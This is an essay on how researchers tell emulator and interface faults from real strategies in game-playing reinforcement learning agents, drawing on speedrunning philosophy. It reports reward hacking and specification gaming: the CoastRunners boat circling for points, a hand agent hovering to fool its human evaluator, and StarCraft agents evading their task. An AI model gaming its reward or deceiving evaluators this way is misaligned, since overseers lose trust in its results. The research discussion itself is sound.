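# Telling emulator and game-engine bugs from new strategies in game-playing AI

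## What runs between a game and a learning agent

Video games are a standard test for programs that learn by trial and error. An agent is a program that chooses a game's inputs. Researchers train it, or select it from many variants, to earn a high reward, which is a number that usually follows the game's score. Many of the games come from the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, and run on modern computers inside an emulator, which is software that imitates the console. Sometimes an agent earns far more points than anyone expected, and researchers have to decide whether the cause is clever play, a bug in the game, or a fault in the software around it.

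Atlantis, a game about defending a city from attack, gives a mild example. A trained agent rarely loses, so its score mostly depends on how long the game lasts. One research group reported 2,311,815 points, the best published Atlantis result at the time. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, judged that figure almost certainly wrong, since it seems impossible to collect so many points in the thirty minutes that such experiments usually allow. They pointed to another paper with the same mistake, which was later corrected. Readers cannot tell good play from long play by the published score alone, because they also need to know every step between the agent's choice and the number in the results table.

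### From a button press to a reward

Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a layer around the Stella emulator. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) presented ALE as a way to test whether one agent could learn many different games. The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit for open-source research software, maintains it today.

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes how an agent's action reaches the game and how the result returns. Suppose the agent is playing Space Invaders and chooses to fire. It sends ALE one of 18 possible actions, which cover nine joystick positions with and without the fire button. ALE passes the action to Stella, which runs the ROM, a file containing the original cartridge's game program, for one frame (a sixtieth of a second). During that frame, the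 game program reads the fire button, moves the aliens and checks for hits. If a shot has landed, the program writes a higher score into the console's 128 bytes of memory. ALE reads that memory, works out a reward, checks whether the game is over, and returns the results to the agent with the new screen.

The Atari 2600 has no standard place to store a score, so each game's programmers chose their own. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) explains that somebody therefore has to find the score in memory and work out what marks the end of play for each game. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* currently lists more than a hundred games.

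Once ALE has the score, the reward is usually a plain subtraction, as Bellemare and colleagues defined it:

$$r_t = \text{score}_t - \text{score}_{t-1}$$

The rewards from a whole game add up to the final score minus the starting score, because the intermediate scores cancel. An agent that maximises total reward therefore maximises the final score that ALE reads from memory, regardless of what put it there.

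The score can be tricky to read correctly. TASVideos' *RAM addresses*, a set of speedrunners' notes on a game for the Nintendo Entertainment System, describes how the game puts new points in a separate store, then adds them to the player's score at 10 or 100 per frame. Software that watched only the score would reward the agent some time after the event that earned the points. For consoles other than the Atari, the Farama Foundation's *Game Integration* guide instructs whoever adds a game to record the score's memory address and its weight in the reward. An error in either affects what the agent learns.

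Most researchers also put another library, such as Gymnasium, between their agent and ALE, and these libraries have their own settings. With the usual settings, the software repeats each chosen action for four frames and gives the agent the last four processed images, so that the agent can see which way things are moving. Castro shows that changing these settings can greatly change an agent's score even when the learning method stays the same.

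### Episodes and time limits

An episode is one play of the game, from its start until the game ends or a time limit stops it. The game usually ends when the player loses the last life. Some libraries instead end a training episode at every lost life. Castro found this option on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 and off by default in Gymnasium and Dopamine. After an episode ends, ALE runs nothing more until it receives its own reset command, which is separate from the console's reset switch. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, this avoids odd situations where a player restarts the game by pressing buttons.

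The time limit exists because a few games might otherwise never finish. In Tennis, an agent that expects to lose points can decline to serve. A common limit is 108,000 frames, or about thirty minutes, which is the default in EnvPool, a library for running many games at once. Other researchers have used five minutes. In a game where the agent does not die, the choice between these two limits makes a sixfold difference to the score, so Toromanoff and colleagues proposed dropping the limit almost entirely and stopping a game only after five minutes without reward.

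When the researchers lifted the limit, the tank game BattleZone would freeze, and more than 20 hours of random inputs neither scored a point nor ended the game. They attributed this to a bug in the emulator. That may well be right, but a freeze caused by the original game program would look the same to the agent, and only a test on a real console could distinguish the two.

Since a 2022 release, ALE has reported separately whether the game ended by itself ("terminated") or the limit cut it off ("truncated"). The difference matters because, as the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains, many learning methods estimate how much reward is still to come. That amount is zero after a real ending but not after a cut-off, so a program that confuses the two learns from wrong estimates.

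### What training favours

A reinforcement learning agent adjusts its behaviour to raise the expected sum of its future rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes points count for a little more when they come sooner. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), the method that made Atari research famous, does this by estimating the sum for each possible action. If some odd sequence of moves happens to bring in 10,000 points, the estimates for the actions leading up to it go up, and the agent makes those moves more often.

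Evolution strategies get a similar result with a cruder method. The software makes many copies of an agent with small random changes to each, lets every copy play, and builds the next generation from the changes that scored best. It doesn't need to work out which moves earned which points. If a copy happens to trigger a bug that gives a huge number of points, it scores best in its generation and its changes carry over to the next.

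Neither procedure accounts for how the agent earned its points. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warn in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that a score is not necessarily a sign of progress, because in some games an agent can loop through small rewards and ignore what a human player would take to be the goal. The best-known case is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners that circled for points and never finished the race.

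The agent often maximises something slightly different from the score. Point values vary so much between games that many researchers clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which gives the agent the same reward for 1 point as for 1,000. Toromanoff and colleagues describe how this leads agents to avoid strikes in Bowling. Knocking the pins down a few at a time yields many small rewards, which after clipping add up to more than one large one. The agent is therefore maximising the reward it receives, even though its play looks stupid.

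Emulated Atari games are almost always deterministic, meaning that the same inputs from the same start give the same result. An agent can therefore score surprisingly well by memorising a sequence of inputs, without using the screen image. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm that records every sequence it has tried and replays the best one. In Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, compared with 3,501 for DQN.

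Their remedy was sticky actions, a setting that makes the emulator sometimes repeat the agent's previous input instead of carrying out the new one. At a repeat probability of 25%, the Brute's average score in Asterix fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. The Farama Foundation recommends 25% because it was the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag. The current "v5" versions of the games use this setting by default and the older "v4" versions do not, so a trick that needs perfect timing may work in v4 and fail in v5. Sticky actions show whether a trick is fragile, but not whether it came from the game or the emulator.

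### Four places where a surprise can arise

A strange score can enter this chain at several points, and the right response depends on which. The illustrations below are invented.

| Source of the surprise | Illustration | What an original console would do |
|---|---|---|
| The game works as designed, but its scoring rule is generous | A fishing game pays ten points for every fish the player throws back, so the agent catches and releases one fish all day. | The same |
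| A bug in the original program | In a maze game, a player who walks through a door on the exact frame when the timer runs out gets the level bonus twice. | The same |
| An emulator fault | The emulator registers collisions one frame late, and a fast ship slips through a wall. | The ship hits the wall |
| An interface fault | The research software reads the wrong byte of memory and pays the agent for its remaining fuel. | The same play, with an ordinary score on the screen |

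An interface fault is an error in the research software around the game, not in the game or the console. Many of the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* include a line or two about such errors. The May 2026 release fixed a fault in the continuous joystick controls, where pushing down and left produced the wrong action. A 2022 release fixed the end-of-game signal in Chopper Command, and a 2017 release fixed how episodes ended in Q\*bert, an arcade game in which an agent later scored nearly a million points.

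Some real cases are hard to classify. In Asterix, Toromanoff and colleagues watched an agent's score climb towards a million and then collapse to values that looked random. The agent was playing almost perfectly, but on reaching a million points it received a reward of −1,000,000, which sent its total back to zero, and it started climbing again. They list this among the bugs of ALE and say that the emulator sends the penalty. But a six-digit score counter and the subtraction given above are enough to produce it. The counter passes 999,999 and restarts from zero, as the game's programmers presumably accepted it would, and software that doesn't allow for this reports an enormous loss. If this explanation is right, the console and the emulator are both working properly and the fault is in the interface. The fault also affects published results, because a weaker agent that stops at 900,000 can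 outrank a stronger one that has passed a million.

The right-hand column of the table shows which faults a real console can reveal. Playing the same inputs on the console exposes an emulator fault, and comparing the console's screen with the recorded reward exposes an interface fault. These tests can't distinguish a generous rule from a bug in the game itself. The fish and the door both behave as programmed on the cartridge, so calling either one a mistake depends on some idea of what the game was supposed to be.

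### Glitches, exploits and speedruns

Speedrunners have argued about this for years and have better terms for it than AI researchers do. Ricksand's *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* takes two definitions from a YouTuber, EZScape. A glitch is an unintended mechanic with an unintended result, such as passing through a solid wall. An exploit is an intended mechanic with an unintended result. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, for example, a character who dies reappears at a set place, and players kill the character on purpose to save themselves the walk. The designers intended the character to reappear there, but didn't intend players to use death as a shortcut. By these definitions, the door that gives its reward twice is a glitch and the endless fishing is an exploit.

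AI papers use "exploit" more loosely than speedrunners do. For example, Machado and colleagues write that an agent can "exploit game bugs" in Q\*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. A speedrunner would call this a glitch. Here, "exploit" has the speedrunners' meaning.

Speedrunning is the practice of finishing a game in the shortest possible time. *Code is Law* (Hemmingsen, 2020) calls it a metagame, meaning that players add their own goals and rules to an existing game. They compete in categories. In any%, the runner only has to reach the ending, normally with glitches allowed. A 100% run typically also requires every optional item and upgrade. Glitchless categories ban glitches, and each game's community decides what counts as one. *Ocarina of Time* players acknowledge in their rules that a glitch is hard to define exactly, so they vote and publish a list of permitted and banned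 techniques.

The maker of a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) builds the run frame by frame in an emulator, retrying as often as needed, and stores it as a file of inputs that anyone can replay. This is much like what the Brute does in Asterix.

### Three views of what settles the matter

One view is that anything the program permits is legitimate play. Another is that play must fit the intended game, so points earned against its evident purpose do not count as success. A third is that neither the code nor the purpose determines what is legitimate until somebody declares a set of rules, as speedrunners do with their categories. These views roughly match three positions in the philosophy of sport that Ricksand discusses: formalism, interpretivism and conventionalism.

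The three views lead to different judgments about the door in the maze game. If the program defines the rules, the second bonus is as valid as the first. If the designers' purpose defines them, the agent has found a flaw in the game and its score overstates how well it plays. On the third view, the answer depends on which category the researchers had entered, and most of them never specified one.

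The emulator fault is harder to settle under all three views. Those who hold that the program decides must say whether they mean the program on the cartridge or the whole software stack the agent faced. Those who appeal to the intended game must say how to find out what the makers of a cartridge from around 1980 had in mind, and whether it matters if they would have been delighted by the trick. Those who rely on declared rules must say who may declare them, and whether a rule still counts if the researchers wrote it after seeing the score.

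## The view that anything the program permits is legitimate play

AI researchers and speedrunners came to this view separately. The researchers wanted to measure how well learning algorithms find reward, and the speedrunners wanted to finish games faster.

### Loopholes as a good sign

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function. A buffer overflow is a programming error that lets data be written outside its assigned memory, and the agent could use it to collect an enormous reward. A programmer would call this a bug, but from the agent's point of view it is "simply how the environment works", and using it is a strategy like any other.

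The argument for this view is that an agent learns what its environment does by acting in it, and nothing it observes distinguishes intended effects from accidental ones. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds made of tiles, includes a boat race in which the agent can earn reward by stepping back and forth on one tile instead of driving around the track. If the agent can't know that this isn't an equally valid way to earn reward, it makes little sense to accuse it of cheating. But its score can be meaningless even if the agent isn't to blame, so researchers need another reason to accept it.

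*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post for the AI company DeepMind, defines its title term as behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses the outcome its designer wanted. In the main example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the blocks was fairly hard, and the agent instead flipped the red block over, which put its bottom face on top.

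Whether exploiting a loophole is a failure depends on why somebody trained the agent. If they wanted stacked blocks, it is a failure, and Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward rather than the learning algorithm. Somebody who develops learning algorithms, however, wants agents that achieve whatever objective they receive. In the post's example, Atari games serve as a benchmark to test whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks, so it doesn't matter whether the agent used a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues even call the loophole a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to reach its objective. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. A strange Atari score could therefore be evidence that an algorithm is better than its rivals.

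They don't extend this tolerance to agents that have a job to do in the world, where the same ingenuity becomes a problem.

### From the Lego block to Move 37

Move 37 is at the other end of their scale from the flipped block. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour told largely by the researchers involved, includes the recollections of David Silver, who was in Seoul with the AlphaGo team. The move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, and Go players learn to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth. Some players thought the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. Marc Lanctot, who was watching with colleagues in London, remembers spending an hour or two trying to work out what the plan could be. AlphaGo won the game, and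 human players now study its ideas.

For a while, the people watching could not tell whether they were seeing a brilliant move or a mistake somewhere between the program and the board. A researcher with an odd Atari score has much the same problem.

Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block and Move 37 on one spectrum and admit that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". They do say that Move 37 came from a correct specification and the flipped block from an incorrect one. That seems right, but a specification is correct when it matches what the designers wanted, and nobody can determine that from the program. An earlier list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, has the same difficulty. It covers behaviours that are "clearly hacks" but describes the category as somewhat vague.

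A mathematical definition doesn't remove the difficulty. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work with two reward functions: a proxy $\tilde{R}$, which the agent optimises, and a true reward $R$, which measures what the designers care about. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. If $J$ stands for the expected total reward of a way of playing, then for any two ways of playing $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

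$$J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi') > J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi) \;\Rightarrow\; J_{R}(\pi') \geq J_{R}(\pi).$$

Skalse and colleagues find that this condition is very strong and that proxies rarely meet it. Stating it also requires two functions, a proxy reward and a true reward, and a game program supplies at most one of them. Someone who believes that the program settles everything can reply that the score *is* the true reward. The two functions are then identical, so the condition holds trivially and nothing an agent does can count as a hack. This position is consistent, and it suits a benchmark in which everybody has agreed to compete for points. But people have to make that agreement, because the code computes a score without determining whether the score is what matters.

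The benchmark argument also has a problem for researchers who care only about algorithms. It depends on the assumption that an agent with a high score has solved something difficult, whatever route it took. Dharna and colleagues report a case where this was false, in which researchers were training agents to command small groups of soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft II. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the rewards went up and everybody thought training was going to plan. In fact, the agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their soldiers. StarCraft II's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle for them, quite competently.

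The agents had succeeded by the stated objective, but the result is very weak evidence about the algorithm, because leaving an area is much easier than coordinating an army. A loophole next to the starting position provides little evidence, but a glitch that takes a long and precise series of moves may well reveal more about an algorithm than ordinary play does. Krakovna and colleagues' argument therefore works for loopholes that are hard to exploit, and researchers have to look at the play to find out whether a loophole is of that kind.

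### Code as physics

Hemmingsen, a philosopher, defends a bolder version of this view for speedrunning. He points out that "law" in the phrase "code is law" can mean a rule, which people can break, or a law of nature, which they can't. He takes a game's code to be mostly the second kind. People sometimes describe speedrunners as walking through walls that the programmers coded to be impassable. Hemmingsen, following the media scholar Rainforest Scully-Blaker, replies that if a character can get through a wall, then the wall's code lets characters through, whatever the programmers intended.

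The programmers' wishes don't bind anyone either. An author expects people to read a book's chapters in order, but a reader who skips around has broken no rule. Hemmingsen compares programmers to the people who build a swimming pool, while the speedrunning community writes the rules of the race. He points out that when a developer removes a glitch in an update, speedrunners often ignore the update and require everyone to use the older version. That would make little sense if they thought the developer set the rules.

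Hemmingsen's main analogy is the Fosbury Flop. High jumpers had used other techniques until Dick Fosbury found a better one without breaking any rules. He used the laws of physics in a way nobody had expected, and jumpers who want to win now have to copy him. Hemmingsen thinks passing through a wall in a game is the same kind of discovery.

The obvious difference is that a glitch can remove most of a game, while the Flop improved on the older techniques by a fairly small amount. In Grand Theft Auto: Vice City, a crime game from 2002, a glitch called Script Stack Underflow cut the any% record from around 53 minutes to 12. The game tracks mission tasks in a stack, which GTA BOOM's *Speedrunner Completes GTA Vice City in 8 Minutes, Ex Developer Weighs In* likens to a to-do list. Speedrunners make the game read from the list when it is empty. This lets them redirect the pointer that selects the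 next code to run, and they send it to the end of the game. The record had fallen to 8 minutes 11 seconds by October 2021, according to Sportskeeda's *GTA Vice City speedrun guide*. In *Ocarina of Time*, a "wrong warp", which sends the player to an unintended place, cut the record from 46 minutes to 21.

The games scholar James Newman compared using such tricks to taking a shortcut that skips half of a running race. Hemmingsen rejects the comparison. He thinks the results are extreme because game physics is much looser than real-world physics. A speedrunner might find a way to cross a whole field in one step, which no rugby player could do. Programmers write code that works well enough when players behave as expected, but it does strange things when they don't.

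This is a good answer to the complaint about size, but Hemmingsen himself raises another disanalogy in a note. The Flop was presumably consistent with what the high jump's rule-makers wanted, while glitches are not what programmers want. He replies that programmers don't make the rules of a speedrun. That is true of speedrunning, where a community debates and votes on the rules. It is less clear who makes the rules when a research group downloads an Atari game and starts training.

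### What speedrunners still forbid

Hemmingsen argues that speedrunning still has rules and is still a game even if everything the code allows is permitted, because speedrunners, like golfers, accept an inefficient way of reaching their goal. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole. The quickest way to see a game's ending would be to hack the software so that it loads the ending at once, but speedrunners have to get there by pressing buttons on a controller. Most of their prohibitions protect that requirement.

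He sorts the prohibitions into four kinds. The broadest is the ban on altered hardware. Because a faster machine can shorten loading times, competitors normally play on the system the game was released for. They may not tilt the cartridge in its slot, which can make the hero of *Ocarina of Time* glitch in useful ways. They also may not watch a live display of the console's memory or use a controller that fires rapidly when they hold down one button. The second ban is on altered code. Players may get through a wall by moving the character, but typing in a command to do it is cheating. The third ban is on faked runs, most often made by splicing together several attempts. The last is on cheat codes, the secret inputs programmers build into a game that let players skip levels or become invincible.

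The ban on altered code has been harder to maintain since January 2020, when players of *Ocarina of Time* discovered stale reference manipulation. Kotaku, a games news site, explains that the game represents each enemy, character and item by a value in memory, and that the trick lets players change this data. Reid (2026), in *Ocarina of Time*, a talk on the record's history, describes how a convoluted series of actions then lets players run any code they like. They can warp anywhere or switch on the debug mode. The any% record had stayed at around 18 minutes for years. It dropped below ten minutes in 2020, and by May 2023 it was 3 minutes 50.95 seconds, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest Any% completion of Zelda*.

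Hemmingsen compares glitching to reading the words of a book in a different order, and hacking to changing the words. Stale reference manipulation alters the game's code, so by this comparison it is hacking. Speedrunners still accept it in any% runs because the player uses only the controller. In practice, then, they ban altering the code by any other means.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions that an agent could in principle run arbitrary code from within Super Mario. If an agent could do this in an Atari game, using only the controls, it could write any score into memory. Anyone who holds that the program decides what counts as legitimate play would have to accept the result as a legitimate high score.

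### The trouble with cheat codes

Ricksand makes the sharpest objection to this view while discussing formalism, the theory that a sport consists entirely of its rules. If a video game's rules are its code, then everything the code does is allowed, including cheat codes, since the original programmers put them there. Only add-on devices that change the code from outside would still be illegal. Yet speedrunners reject cheat codes in every category, and Scully-Blaker's *A Practiced Practice* defines speedrunning partly by the absence of cheats and cheat devices.

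Calling the code physics instead of rules doesn't help. Sonic the Hedgehog has a secret input that lets the player choose the starting level, and that input is as much a part of the game's physics as a gap in a wall.

Hemmingsen had dealt with this problem a year before Ricksand's article appeared. He first rejects some simpler explanations of why cheat codes are illegal in speedruns. Entering codes before the run begins can't be the reason, because speedrunners also ban the codes in *Grand Theft Auto IV* that players can enter on the character's mobile phone during play. Reducing the skill that a run requires can't be the reason either, because permitted glitches do the same. The Infinite Sword glitch in *Ocarina of Time* makes the hero practically invincible, and glitches in *Sonic* skip nearly the whole of some levels.

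His own explanation ranks three values. Skill, the lowest, accounts for the bans on special controllers and edited code, because these would let a worse player beat a better one. The next is knowledge, the understanding of a game that the community builds together. It must outrank skill, because speedrunners accepted the Vice City glitch even though it removed most of the skilful play. The highest is subversion, which means playing against the designers' intentions or without regard for them. Using a cheat code takes knowledge but follows the programmers' plan, whereas using a glitch subverts it.

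This fits speedrunners' behaviour well, but it undoes much of the original argument. Hemmingsen began by saying that the programmers' intentions were irrelevant, and now the legality of a trick depends on them. For example, the same ten button presses might make the character invincible in two games, in one because a programmer added the sequence as a treat for players, and in the other because of a mistake in the code. On Hemmingsen's account, the sequence is allowed only in the second game. He more or less accepts this, and remarks in a note that a glitch the designers included on purpose is arguably a cheat.

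Deciding such cases requires evidence about what the designers meant, so their intentions matter again, but with the opposite effect. A shortcut is now illegal because the designers wanted it. Ricksand, who prefers a test based on what is possible in a game's fictional world, points out that if actual intentions settled the matter, and designers had left glitches in deliberately, someone would have to find out why each glitch was there. That may be impossible for an old cartridge.

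A defender of the view could avoid all this by allowing cheat codes. This has some merit for a benchmark, since ALE's 18 actions allow about 3.6 trillion ten-step sequences, and an algorithm that reliably found a ten-step code with no reward along the way would be remarkable. But its score would not measure how well it plays. The defender could instead ban cheat codes by agreement, but then a declared set of rules, rather than the program, would determine what counts as legitimate play.

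### Which program is the game?

The "code is law" view also depends on knowing which code is meant. An Atari agent usually plays a ROM in an emulator, inside research software that calculates the reward. All of this is the agent's environment, so if any strategy that works there is valid, the agent may exploit a fault in the emulator or the reward calculation as freely as a bug in the game itself. Dharna and colleagues draw the same lesson from StarCraft II, where the learning algorithm treats the game and the software wrapped around it as one thing, and the fault lay between them.

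An experiment with the shooting game Doom shows a problem with this view. Dharna and colleagues recount how Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the game, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent found a way of moving that, in some rounds, kept the monsters from ever shooting a fireball. When a fireball began to form, the agent put it out by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. The agent also had access to the network's internal state, which is roughly the advantage speedrunners deny players by banning live displays of memory. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that such a policy will look good in the imitation but fail in the actual game.

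Hardly anyone would say that this agent had found a new strategy for Doom. If the errors in a poor copy of Doom aren't part of Doom, it is hard to see why the errors in a very good copy of an Atari game should be part of that game. Krakovna and colleagues call the exploitation of simulator bugs a failure of abstraction, meaning that the designer made a false assumption about the simulator. A researcher who assumes that an emulator behaves like the console makes the same mistake.

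A defender of this view could reply that the Doom imitation contained none of Doom's code, whereas an Atari emulator runs the original program. The program on the cartridge would then set the rules, and the emulator would only stand in for the hardware. A score that depended on an emulator fault would not count, just as a score obtained by tilting the cartridge would not. This is probably the most defensible form of the view, but it gives up the claim that whatever works for the agent is valid.

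Speedrunners evidently tolerate some substitutes for the original console and not others, and the game's code alone doesn't determine which. In 2015 they found a glitch in *Ocarina of Time* that saved more than a minute. According to an entry on TASVideos, it needed a particular video plugin in an emulator and was impossible in the same game on a Nintendo 64 under normal circumstances. Yet the record that Guinness World Records lists for 2023 was also set without a Nintendo 64, on the Wii Virtual Console, Nintendo's own service for running old games on a later machine.

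Hemmingsen writes that if a swimmer broke the world record in a pool on the moon, people would be unlikely to treat the time as comparable with ordinary ones. The swimmer wouldn't have cheated. By the same reasoning, researchers can fairly compare two agents that ran in the same version of the same emulator, even if both used one of its faults. But they can't fairly compare either agent with a person who played on the console unless they first establish that the trick would have worked there too.

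## The view that the intended game decides

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game for web browsers. An agent outscored human players by circling for points without finishing the race. It needed no emulator and, as far as anyone has reported, exploited no bug. On the view that play has to fit the intended game, this is a failure. But "intended" is harder to define here, because every part of the game seems to have worked as its makers meant it to.

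### The boat in the lagoon

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They were using Universe, OpenAI's new software that let an agent play ordinary computer games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. Most people think the aim of CoastRunners is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course.

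Clark and Amodei assumed that a high score would reflect good racing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It learned to turn in a large circle and reach the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally, and on average about 20 percent more than human players.

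That figure is a very poor measure of racing, though it measures points fairly. Clark and Amodei don't report whether the human players were trying to score or to win. If they were trying to win, as most people would, the figure compares two different activities. OpenAI seems right to have presented the result as an example of a badly chosen reward rather than as a record. The cause was also easy to find, since anyone watching the boat can see where the points come from.

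### Who chose the reward?

Later accounts disagree about this. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent received a "shaping reward" for hitting green blocks along the track. Researchers add shaping rewards for steps towards a goal because an agent rewarded only at the finish line may never learn to get there. But these extra rewards can change which behaviour earns the most reward overall.

One kind of shaping reward avoids this. The researchers give each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be the distance the boat has covered along the course. They then pay the agent for the change in potential when it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

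$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the same discount on later rewards as before. If $\gamma$ is 1, a boat that circles back to its starting point loses exactly as much reward as it gained. A fixed reward for each target doesn't cancel this way, so the boat can collect it on every lap.

This explains well why the loop scored well, but the record doesn't support the idea that researchers added the reward. According to OpenAI, CoastRunners players score by hitting targets, so the points are part of the game. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which announced the software about two weeks earlier, is consistent with this. For browser games like this one, a neural network read the score off the screen and the software passed it to the agent as a reward. The announcement mentions experiments with several racing games but doesn't name CoastRunners. Broadview Press' *Case Study*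 (2025), a textbook exercise, also attributes the points to the game's "built-in scoring function", although it wrongly calls CoastRunners an Atari game.

The points in the lagoon are part of the game, so a person could also circle there and outscore people who race. If OpenAI had added those points, the loop would be a flaw in the research software, and a person playing the ordinary game would gain nothing by visiting the lagoon. OpenAI's actual mistake was to treat the game's score as a measure of racing.

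### Three ways to tell an agent what a race is

Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies. One was for the agent to learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course. OpenAI was already using human demonstrations in Universe, but mainly to give agents a start before they learned from the reward. That probably wouldn't have been enough here. An agent that begins by racing can still discover the lagoon once it is learning from points, so it would have to learn from imitation instead of the score.

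People could also judge the agent's episodes or share the controls with it. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. But human judges can be fooled. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to grasp an object with a simulated hand but learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that the person evaluating it thought it had succeeded.

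The last suggestion was to train an agent on many similar games and have it infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. Since racing games usually reward finishing, the agent might prioritize finishing the race in CoastRunners too. But Clark and Amodei worried that an agent trained on many games with a small penalty for driving off the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as a minor mistake in a new setting where the stakes were higher. They also worried that a neural network used to infer the reward might assign high rewards to strange situations that match no reasonable goal.

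Each of these remedies draws the purpose of the game from people or other games rather than from the CoastRunners program, which already had a clear rule for awarding points.

### The ideal player

Scholars of speedrunning have looked for a general way to describe play that respects a game. Scully-Blaker divides speedruns into two types, one of which is the finesse run. In a finesse run, the player acts like an extreme version of the designer's ideal player and uses no glitches that break the game. Scully-Blaker's example is a 2011 run of Super Mario Bros. that took 4 minutes 58 seconds, when an ordinary player would need about an hour. The runner took advantage of some design oversights, such as the exact areas in which enemies can hurt Mario, but stayed within the boundaries of the game's world.

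In a deconstructive run, the player uses glitches to break the scripted order of events, and may skip hours of play. Super Mario 64 has 120 stars, and a player normally needs 70 to face the final boss. In 2011, a runner beat the boss without collecting any, in 6 minutes 41 seconds.

Scully-Blaker also separates implicit rules from explicit ones. Implicit rules are what an average player assumes from the look and story of a game, such as that the hero of *Ocarina of Time* can't pass through a closed door. Explicit rules are what the program does, including the exceptions. In one temple, a well-timed sideways hop pushes the hero slightly into a wall, and from there he can jump through the door and skip the first three dungeons. On this account, speedrunners break only implicit rules, because explicit rules "cannot be broken".

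A note extends these terms to how a game calculates points, so they apply to CoastRunners too. The game's implicit rule is that points come from racing well, while its explicit rule is that a target gives points again each time it reappears. The agent's loop is hard to classify as a type of play because the designer's ideal player would hardly abandon the race to sail in circles, but the agent used no glitch.

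Ricksand finds the same gap in speedrunning. Players of *Ocarina of Time* often walk backwards because it is faster than walking forwards. They also use damage boosts, in which the hero jumps off a ledge carrying a bomb and the explosion throws him further than he could normally jump. In one temple, the designers expected players to jump between platforms, but speedrunners run straight across the lava and accept a small injury. Deathwarps, the deliberate deaths that move the hero across the map, are a similar case. An ideal player presumably doesn't get hurt or die on purpose, so runs with these injuries and deaths aren't finesse runs. But explosions, lava and death all work as the designers meant, so the runs aren't deconstructive either.

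The average player is no easier to define. Ricksand asks whether this means the people who bought the game on its release or the people who play it now, in which case the implicit rules would change with the audience. A fantasy setting also gives players little reason to assume anything about walls. *Ocarina of Time* has a dungeon full of solid-looking walls that the player has to walk through.

### The umpire's answer

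Philosophers of sport have a theory, called interpretivism or broad internalism, for cases that the written rules don't cover. It holds that a sport consists of its rules and conventions together with the principles that make sense of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) illustrates it with a baseball game from 1887. Reddy Mack of Louisville had just scored when he got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher and let a teammate score behind him. The rules banned only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack had stopped being a runner when he reached home plate.

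The umpire called the teammate out anyway. The philosopher John Russell defends the decision by arguing that the game would otherwise probably have turned into wrestling. Baseball tests running, batting, throwing and catching, so the umpire was right to supply a rule that protected those skills. The league later wrote such a rule down.

An umpire could treat CoastRunners in much the same way. Nothing in its scoring forbids circling, but if every boat stayed in the lagoon there would be no race. On this view, the points exist to support a contest of racing, which gives a reason for a ruling that may seem obvious even without a theory.

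Such rulings are harder when people disagree about what a game tests. For example, timing a burning boat to hit three targets on every lap also takes skill. Critics of interpretivism say that its principles are too vague to guide decisions and that sport has values besides excellence. *Revisiting broad internalism* (Tao, 2025) argues that Russell's idea of sporting excellence needs more development and should include moral virtues. Including them might help in judging an unsporting baseball player, but would help little in judging the boat's strategy.

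Ricksand sees a bigger problem for speedrunners. On the best interpretation of most games, the aim isn't to finish as fast as possible, so interpretivism seems to count against speedrunning altogether. A narrower version would interpret each mechanic separately. Players could then run past enemies, which is an ordinary use of running, but couldn't slip through walls. This version also excludes deathwarps and damage boosts, because players are meant to avoid death and injury, so the runs it allows are close to finesse runs.

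Ricksand also considers treating these tricks as strategic fouls, as when a basketball player fouls on purpose and accepts the penalty. Unlike a cheat, who hopes to escape detection, a player who deathwarps needs the game to register the death. The comparison fits the CoastRunners agent fairly well, if fires and collisions count as penalties. But many exploits carry no penalty, and Ricksand concludes that the comparison gives little guidance.

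### What is true in the game's world

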